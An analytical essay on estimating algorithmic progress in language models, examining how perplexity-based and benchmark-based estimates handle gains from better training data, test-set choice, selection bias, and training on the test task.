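Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted results for models left out of the fit. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the preferred formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from the different formulas gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The abstract rounds these figures to about 8 months and 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues describe the pooled interval as 90% in the abstract but as 95% in the body of the paper.

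The first preprint gave the same halving time of 8 months, but with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, much narrower than 2 to 22. Over a year, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 64 if they halved every 2 months, but by a factor of less than 1.5 if they halved every 22. The central estimate compounds to a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of this to innovations whose gain grows with compute.

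The preprint also includes a cruder check that doesn't depend on the formula. Ho and colleagues took three models and traced how much compute later models used to reach about the same perplexity. That compute halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. These figures support a fast rate, but like the formula, they combine gains from data and algorithms.

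### Better text or better use of text?

Suppose we split the growth in effective data into two factors. Let q be how much there is to learn from each token, compared with the reference year, and u how well the training method exploits each token. Then

D_eff = D × q × u

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the data term in the loss is 0.34 at 100 billion tokens. It falls to 0.28 if a new filter doubles q, and it falls by the same amount if a new optimizer doubles u while the text stays the same. The formula contains only the product of q and u, and β′ is the sum of their growth rates. Adding more models to the dataset would make the estimate of that sum more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two rates, because the dataset records how many tokens each model trained on and not what was in them.

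Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation in their preprint, warning that the measured reductions "pertain to both algorithmic improvements and data quality improvements". In the NeurIPS version, they state that the model "is not equipped to distinguish between these effects". So the 8-month figure, which forecasters often cite as the speed of algorithmic progress, has included data quality from the beginning, in a proportion that Ho and colleagues could not estimate.

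The ambiguity matters because effective data accounts for nearly all of the result. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among the factors that changed. The method switches the factors from old to new one at a time, records how much each switch lowers the predicted perplexity, and averages over every possible order. The rows below are from the preprint's table, which has columns for both efficiency terms. RNNs and LSTMs are older kinds of network that process text one token at a time.

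| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) → GPT-2 (2019) | 42.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | 21.8% |
| LSTM (2016) → Gopher (2021) | 63.2% | 22.3% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Transformer (2018) → Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Data efficiency is about seven times as large as parameter efficiency in every row. The NeurIPS version drops the parameter-efficiency column because its values are "almost always 0%".

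These shares come from point estimates, and the split between the two efficiency terms is very uncertain. The preprint's central values imply that effective data grew about 2.5× a year and effective parameters about 6% a year, but neither growth rate differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a high value for one came with a low value for the other, so the total stayed positive while the split varied. The data therefore constrain α′ + β′ much better than β′ alone.

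A large data-efficiency term also doesn't mean that better text produced most of the gain, since the whole term could be u. At least one large gain in the period came from a change to the model. In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), or about 23% of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale.

I would put little weight on the contrast with the image results as evidence that better text contributed a lot to progress in language. In vision, progress acted mostly through compute and hardly through data. This fits with the fact that researchers used the same few image collections for years, while the text corpora kept changing. However, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has a compute term where Ho and colleagues' has a parameter term, so a gain that counts as compute efficiency in one study could count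 as data efficiency in the other.

### Why the choice of test text matters

Every model in the study is tested on the same texts, but a model predicts a text better if it trained on similar text, whether or not it is better at anything else. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, at a fixed corpus size, lowered perplexity on WikiText by 32%, from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change was equivalent to nearly four years of progress on the test. Some of the gain may reflect better text in general, but WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, so adding Wikipedia to the corpus would lower perplexity on it in any case.

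The same problem affects comparisons over time. Many early models were trained only on the benchmark's own training set, which closely resembles the test set. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that excluded Wikipedia, so its WikiText score understates its ability. Later developers usually included Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues expect the overall effect on their estimate to be minor, since most of the models they studied were pretrained on a large corpus.

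Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so each has a total loss of 300. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 3.0 and its perplexity is about 20. If the second model's tokenizer cuts it into 120 tokens, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12, even though its predictions are no better. In one older network, switching from whole words to word fragments lowered perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size to check whether such changes had distorted their result, and the halving time was 8.0 months, almost the same as before.

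Researchers can correct for the tokenizer, for instance by measuring loss per byte of text, but no similar correction exists for the choice of test text. For example, suppose a laboratory trains the same model twice with the same compute, once on an unfiltered corpus and once on a filtered one. Suppose also that doubling the compute would lower the loss by 0.05 on any test.

| Test text (invented figures) | Loss, unfiltered | Loss, filtered | Compute-equivalent gain |
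|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 2.60 | 2.50 | 4× |
| Forum posts | 3.10 | 3.15 | 0.5× |
| Half of each | 2.85 | 2.825 | 1.4× |

The filter improves predictions of encyclopaedia articles as much as two doublings of compute would, but worsens predictions of forum posts as much as halving compute would. An analyst who tested on forum posts would therefore conclude that the laboratory's methods had got worse. On a test set of one third encyclopaedia text and two thirds forum text, the filter would show no effect. Only the test text differs between these cases. The real comparison of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu shows the same pattern, with the filtered corpus giving better predictions of research papers and worse predictions of Reddit posts.

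### What a given loss is worth

The measured gain from a model-side improvement depends less on the choice of test. The best evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different points in training. The paper plots each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another text or on a set of benchmark questions, where loss measures how badly the model predicted the correct answer.

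As a model trains, its points trace a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and trained again. If the new points fall on the old curve, a given loss on the first text still goes with the same loss on the second, even if the change made training faster. Model size, context length and optimizer settings left the curve almost unchanged. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference, and so did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a quite different architecture. Changing the training corpus moved the points to a new curve.

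The curves can be far apart, as the paper's results show for a Mamba model with 421 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens of each corpus. The Pile, used here without its copyrighted parts, is an older public corpus that mixes many sources.

| Training corpus | Loss on C4 | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average loss on five texts | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
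| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 raises the loss on C4 text by 0.49 and lowers it on FineWeb-Edu text by 0.41, so the change of sign in the invented example also happens in practice. Averaged over five texts, the two models have nearly the same loss. But FineWeb-Edu lowers the loss on benchmark answers by 0.87, so an analyst who had only the average would wrongly conclude that it had contributed nothing. For comparison, replacing Mamba with Llama while keeping FineWeb-Edu changes the benchmark loss by 0.16.

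The model trained on The Pile has the lowest average loss on text, but only because one of the five texts comes from The Pile. Without that text, its average loss is the highest of the three models. On the benchmark average, about two thirds of FineWeb-Edu's advantage over C4 comes from MMLU alone, and the C4 model is better on HellaSwag and PIQA. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests, so part of its advantage also comes from training on text that resembles the test.

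These results suggest that perplexity-based estimates capture gains from better architectures more reliably than gains from better data. A new architecture that lowers the loss on WikiText will probably lower the loss on benchmark questions by about as much as extra training on the same corpus would. A better corpus can improve benchmark results while leaving the WikiText loss unchanged or even raising it. The estimate by Ho and colleagues therefore includes data quality only to the extent that better text helped models predict Wikipedia and newspaper articles.

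The evidence is limited because the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found that gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. Changes to the model can therefore affect this relationship too, although the common ones mostly don't.

The issue became more pressing in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories could use perplexity to track one another's progress and agree on limits. He published the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, for OpenAI's own models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The test set is a fixed, held-out snapshot of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining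 metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

A fixed test set is a sensible way to compare one company's models over time, but changes in their training text still affect the result. Training on more code similar in style to OpenAI's snapshot would lower the loss on it, but better medical text might not. Comparisons between companies are harder still. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different tokenizers and datasets give different scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers the laboratories' scores not directly comparable.

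Mowshowitz also points out that the published scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That is probably most of the explanation, but the scores would also barely change if better training text made the models more capable without helping them predict OpenAI's code.

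### Better corpora at bigger laboratories

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good at using parameters and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is hard to believe and can distort the result. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute and data to use after testing their methods in small experiments. The quality of a laboratory's methods may therefore be correlated with the size of its training runs, in which case an analyst who can see only the size will misjudge how much each contributes.

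Whitfill adds a term ε to the formula for how far a laboratory is above or below the average of its year. He simplifies the loss to its data term and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

β_year is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss at a fixed corpus size. The rate of progress is β_year/β, which converts that fall into an equivalent growth in data. The dataset doesn't include ε, so the analyst has to fit the equation without it. If laboratories with large corpora also have high ε, the fit attributes their low loss to corpus size, which makes the estimate of β too high and the rate of progress too low. If laboratories with high ε use smaller corpora, the rate is too high. Whitfill proves that, under mild assumptions, the error in the rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and corpus size.

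This applies to data quality because ε includes anything that makes a laboratory's tokens more useful. Suppose that in the same year one laboratory trains on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and a richer one trains on 400 billion tokens of filtered text, each worth two ordinary tokens. The richer laboratory has the equivalent of 800 billion ordinary tokens. An analyst who sees a fourfold difference in size, but a difference in loss that fits an eightfold one, will estimate a β that is 1.5 times too high, since ln 8/ln 4 = 1.5. This attributes part of the gain from filtering to scale, so the estimated rate of progress will be at least a third too low, provided that corpora grow over time.

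Whitfill considers this pattern plausible, since the firms with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineering. But he argues that the opposite pattern could also hold, because a laboratory with better methods can beat its competitors without collecting as much data.

Filtering is another reason to expect the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues measure D as the size of the corpus, not as the number of tokens processed in training. A developer who discards eleven twelfths of a corpus, as FineWeb-Edu's filter does, therefore cuts D while raising the quality of the text. Including many such models would raise the estimated rate of progress. The strict classifiers of 2024 came too late to affect models published by 2023, but an updated estimate would have to account for them. Counting tokens processed instead would avoid some of the problem. Ho and colleagues tried several ways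 of doing this in the preprint, and the median halving time ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months, depending mainly on how they treated models with an unknown number of passes over the corpus.

Whitfill simulated the size of the error, using the real corpus sizes and dates from the study and an assumed true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality and corpus size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact values too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

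Selection bias may make the estimated rate of progress too high. Ho and colleagues estimate a β of about 0.04, while Whitfill puts it at about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the training method stays the same. If selection bias explained the whole gap, Ho and colleagues' rate would be roughly nine times too high, or seven times using the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues explain the gap differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which formulas with small and large exponents make similar predictions. A ninefold error therefore seems unlikely, but Whitfill's note does show that the published interval of 2 to 22 months leaves out a source of error that could be large.

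Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or they could keep using published results and look for something that changed laboratories' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. To learn about data from the experiments, they would also have to assign the corpus separately from the training method, so that they could separate the effect of a good laboratory's text from the effect of its algorithms.

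## What do benchmark-based estimates do with better data?

Benchmark-based estimates count better training text whenever it raises test scores, even if it doesn't help a model predict Wikipedia articles. They therefore include much more of the gain from filtering than perplexity-based estimates do. They also include gains from text that mainly prepares a model for the tests, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came that way.

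### From 38 benchmarks to one capability score

A single benchmark is no use for tracking progress over many years. If it is hard, all the early models score about zero, and if it is easy, all the recent ones score nearly 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing 38 benchmarks on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks, and assumed that

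score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took none of the same tests, provided other models' scores link those tests.

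To fix the scale, the team gave WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) has 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 will score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 will score 93%. These scores are close because the test is easy for both models. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 would score 26%.

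The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend. The capability of the leading models still rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A single score doesn't show differences between skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. A developer with better mathematics text can therefore raise a model's overall score without improving all of its skills.

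### Separating compute from everything else

To get from capability to algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues relate each model's capability to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b, which they call algorithmic quality, is the part of its capability that compute doesn't explain. Solving for compute gives F = exp((C − b)/k). If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

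Estimating k is hard because training compute grew as methods improved. The team used three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. They assume that models in a family share the same algorithms and data, so that differences in capability within a family come from compute alone. The average slope is 0.168, so doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, units of capability.

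With k known, b is simply C − k log F for every other model. Among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly reduction in compute is

exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

Better data can't affect k as long as the text is the same within each family. The text can differ between families, and any gain from better text goes into b. Suppose a laboratory keeps its architecture, optimizer and compute budget but switches to a corpus with a compute-equivalent gain of 3×. Capability rises by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.185 units. Since compute hasn't changed, b rises by the same amount, which is more than 60% of its average yearly increase. A new optimizer with a gain of 3× would raise b just as much, so "algorithmic quality" is a misleading name for b.

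The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly reduction in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for less of the improvement, so b rises faster, and the divisor in Δb/k is smaller. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Training the small models in a family on better text than the large ones, such as text written by the largest model, would produce a low k. As far as the team knows, Meta did not do this with the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

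Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried other methods. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave a value of 0.22 and a yearly reduction of only 2.7×. They expect this slope to be too high, since models with more compute also tended to have better methods. Better data would bias it in the same way. If corpora improved while compute budgets grew, some of the gain from better text would be attributed to compute in the pooled slope. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20× a year. They also looked at how much less compute later models used to reach the same narrow range of capability. Those estimates ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

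### Catching up and moving ahead

Aaron Scher used the last of these methods to reach a much higher estimate. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which published a summary titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025.

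Scher took a series of score thresholds and listed, for each one, the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slopes correspond to yearly reductions in compute of about 2× to 30,000×, with a median of 16×. An average weighted by how much he trusted each threshold is about 60×. He expected a 20× reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

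The 30,000× figure comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach. Grok 3 was trained with an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with a much lower compute estimate. A week of algorithmic progress can't explain a drop of an order of magnitude. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer figure.

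Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reach a known capability with less compute than the first developer used. Frontier progress is how far better methods push the best models beyond what anyone has achieved, for a given growth in compute. Dates, scores and compute estimates are enough to measure catch-up progress but not frontier progress, which depends on how old methods would have performed with more compute.

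Better data may matter more for catching up than for advancing the frontier. A developer who is behind can train on text written by the leading model, which wasn't possible before that model existed. This reduces the compute the follower needs for training, but it doesn't give the leader a way to go further. A forecaster estimating how soon a capability will spread to smaller companies can use Scher's figure directly. Applying it to the next leading model requires a separate argument that progress at the frontier happens at a similar rate to catching up.

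Scher checked his trend against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about 11 times less training compute and scored higher. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Answering therefore used up some of the compute saved in training, and this kind of estimate doesn't count compute used for answering.

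Epoch AI makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 from 2020 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025, which used about the same amount of training compute. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and gpt-oss-20b scores far higher. Epoch uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert this improvement into a gain of about 2× to 5× a year.

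GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. OpenAI reports that the newer model has 20.9 billion, of which only 3.6 billion are active for any one token. By C ≈ 6ND, counting only active parameters, equal compute means that the newer model trained on roughly 49 times as many tokens as GPT-3 (175/3.6). OpenAI could also draw on five more years of work on web corpora, and it trained the model to reason before answering. The comparison doesn't require a capability scale, but the gain of 2× to 5× still combines the effects of a sparser architecture, a different balance of parameters and tokens, better text and new post-training.

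### Why the gap is not data's share

| Estimate | Models released | Measure of performance | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 perplexity-based estimate | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on Wikipedia and news | About 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6× |
| MIRI (Scher) | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI (gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3) | 2020–2025 | MMLU | 2× to 5× |

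Benchmarks pick up more of the gain from filtering, but the ratio of 6 to 3, a factor of 2 a year, does not measure data's contribution, partly because the 3× already includes some improvement in data quality.

The two estimates also cover different periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that leading models' capability began growing nearly twice as fast around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their detection method often gives false alarms, but if this change is real, the perplexity-based estimate stops just before progress sped up. Anything that changed after 2023 could explain the difference between the estimates.

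Post-training is an obvious candidate, because the perplexity-based estimate covers only pretraining, whereas most benchmark scores come from finished models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With newer post-training techniques, the same $2 million could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. An analyst who compares training compute would record a gain of nearly 10×, even if the pretraining corpus had stayed the same. Some of that gain may still come from data, since post-training uses its own examples and tasks, but none of it comes from filtering web pages.

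Scores also rise when a model is allowed to write more before it answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), performance on TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, was still improving at a limit of 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. For its index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so a model that makes good use of extra tokens gets a higher b.

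The choice of statistical method alone changes the benchmark-based estimates by more than the gap to be explained. With the same scale of capability, the 2025 paper's estimates range from 2.7× to 20× depending on the method, while the gap is between 3× and 6×.

### Teaching a skill, practising the test and leaking the answers

A new corpus can raise a model's chemistry score for different reasons. Textbooks may teach the model chemistry. Multiple-choice quizzes on other subjects may teach it to answer with a letter from A to D, or a web page may contain the exam questions with their answers. If each of these adds five points, each adds the same amount to b, even though only the textbooks make the model better at chemistry.

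*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes leaked questions, usually called contamination, from overtraining on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much the overtraining matters. They consider it reasonable, not cheating, for developers to prepare a model for the tasks it will face, but they think comparisons between models with different amounts of preparation are misleading.

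The researchers tested 56 base models (models without post-training) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This shrank the newer models' lead to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

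The older models benefited most. Some that had scored at the level of random guessing made double-digit gains, while the newer models improved comparatively little, possibly because they had already had similar training. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, which then scored 8.6 and 22.3 points higher than the rest. The extra training alone can therefore create gaps as large as those between generations of models.

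Changing the question format had a similar effect. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model gives to each full answer, without showing it the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple-choice tests, and they used the full-answer method for MMLU, which is normally multiple-choice.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, full answers | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after the same extra training |
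|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice. Leaked answers can't explain this, because a model that had memorised them should do well in either format.

Training on practice questions can produce a large compute-equivalent gain. Without it, the older models only started to beat random guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times less, and the practice took very little compute. An analyst who looked only at the compute needed to beat guessing would report a 23× gain from text that had taught the models hardly any new facts. Across all compute budgets, the best scores for a given budget had improved since November 2023, but that improvement was about six times smaller once all models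 had the same preparation.

The finding applies to filtered corpora because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count choosing a corpus by its benchmark results as an implicit way of training on the test task, and the developers of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline chose theirs this way. The best filter for DCLM-Baseline also used instruction-and-answer pairs as examples of good text. Some of the gain from such filters may therefore come from practice at answering questions.

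But the experiment doesn't show that the newer models had learned nothing more. The mathematics data for GSM8K contained 600,000 problems, or about 200 million tokens, and a model that works through them has learned some mathematics. The older models may have learned in fine-tuning what the newer ones had learned in pretraining. Equal scores at equal compute can also hide progress, because developers had begun to train small models for longer than is efficient. Llama 3 8B matches Llama 2 70B, which used similar compute. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the scaling law predicts a slightly higher loss for the smaller model (1.95 compared with 1.92), so something other than scale made up the difference.

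*It's All Training* (2026) finds a gain from better data that remains after practice with the test format. The paper compares 600-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they were pretrained on a corpus written by models, English Wikipedia, or educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until they received about 100 million tokens of conversations and practice questions, including the same MMLU practice set. Even then, they trailed the model trained on the model-written corpus by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. The practice material included no worked reasoning, so some of the remaining gap may come from another kind of preparation. The models were also small, and both of the weaker ones stayed at chance on MMLU.

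The evidence on leaked answers has become more worrying. In 2024, removing passages that matched MMLU and HellaSwag questions from DCLM-Baseline didn't lower the scores. But by November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) had shown base models reproducing complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the input. The paper also cites a test that makes small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Scores for recent models dropped by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points, though the changes may have made some tasks harder. Epoch's index includes DeepSWE, so any inflation in its scores affects the index's capability scores.

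Constant inflation would not affect the estimated rate of progress, because it would raise every model's b equally. The estimated rate is too high if newer models are better prepared for the tests than older ones, and both the 2025 and the 2026 results suggest that they are.

### Do models improve at what they weren't trained for?

The usual reply is that models also get better at tasks their developers didn't prepare them for. Anson Ho makes this reply in his essay for Epoch AI, where he thinks training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, "because we do see models generalizing to some extent".

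His own data offer some support. Ho, Denain and colleagues made two estimates of capability, one from benchmarks on which at least one major developer had publicly reported results and one from benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. That difference is about a fifth of what the leading models gain in a year, and it could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the comparison rests on only 19 benchmarks and a developer can prepare a model for a type of task without reporting a result on it.

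They also compared capability with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a person. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) and better than a typical single benchmark did (0.62), so the combined score reflects something that carries over to longer tasks. Epoch has since added the time horizons to its index, so they can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

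In the most direct experiment, reported in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (November 2026), Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games without checks. When the models then faced a check for the first time, they ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models with normal training (68% to 71%). They had learned to judge moves in a situation absent from their training data.

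They had not learned that a check restricts which moves are legal. In a related experiment, the researchers left checks in the games but gave the model no training signal on the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model. Once the researchers restored the signal, the models needed less than 1% of the usual number of tokens to learn the skill, not counting a short warm-up without those examples. A 7-billion-parameter language model relearned a withheld programming language in much the same way.

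This helps explain why a little practice had a large effect on the older models in the MMLU experiment. General training had already given them most of what they needed, and the practice questions supplied the rest. So models do generalise, but someone relying on a benchmark can still credit a small amount of targeted text with an ability that came mostly from the rest of the corpus.

Progress has also been uneven across tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores achievable at each pretraining budget. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding those limits. If developers had become several times more efficient at training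 in general, the limits should have risen on all six benchmarks, except where scores were already close to their ceiling.

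## How much of the measured gain came from data and how much from models?

Developers usually improve training data and methods at the same time, so comparing published models rarely shows which produced the gain. In August 2025, Beren Millidge pointed to two models that seem to differ mainly in their training data. He calls the architecture and training setup of Alibaba's Qwen3 practically identical to those of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge credits almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes a great deal of model-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages.

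This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Training a model of a given size on a larger corpus takes more compute, so some of Qwen3's advantage comes from scale, and better post-training may explain more of it. Millidge offers the claim as a judgement from experience in the field. He explains that direct evidence is scarce because no company has released the most informative kind of model, which would be one of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's.

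Anson Ho raises a similar suspicion in an essay for Epoch AI, based on the overall numbers. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If compute requirements had fallen tenfold every year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and Ho doesn't think the two architectures look different enough for that. He considers better data a plausible explanation, along with model improvements whose benefits grow with compute.

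Millidge proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the data from that of the training recipe. Researchers would train four models, each with the same amount of compute, one for each combination of a 2022 or 2025 recipe with a 2022 or 2025 corpus. The results would show how much each change contributes alone and how much they contribute together. He said he would bet heavily that the data contributed more, but that he could be wrong.

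### A grid of recipes and corpora

A year later, Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an openly published model recipe and a public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and each fixes the architecture, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and corpus at several compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and repeated runs with different random seeds.

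Because the training text varied, Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss. Instead, they used OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. These scores are noisier than loss, and Patel and Han acknowledge that their results are noisy.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for model recipes. A developer could therefore reach the old score with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by changing only the corpus, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by changing only the recipe. Spread evenly, the gains are about 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× for models. The error bars on Patel and Han's own yearly rates show one standard deviation, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

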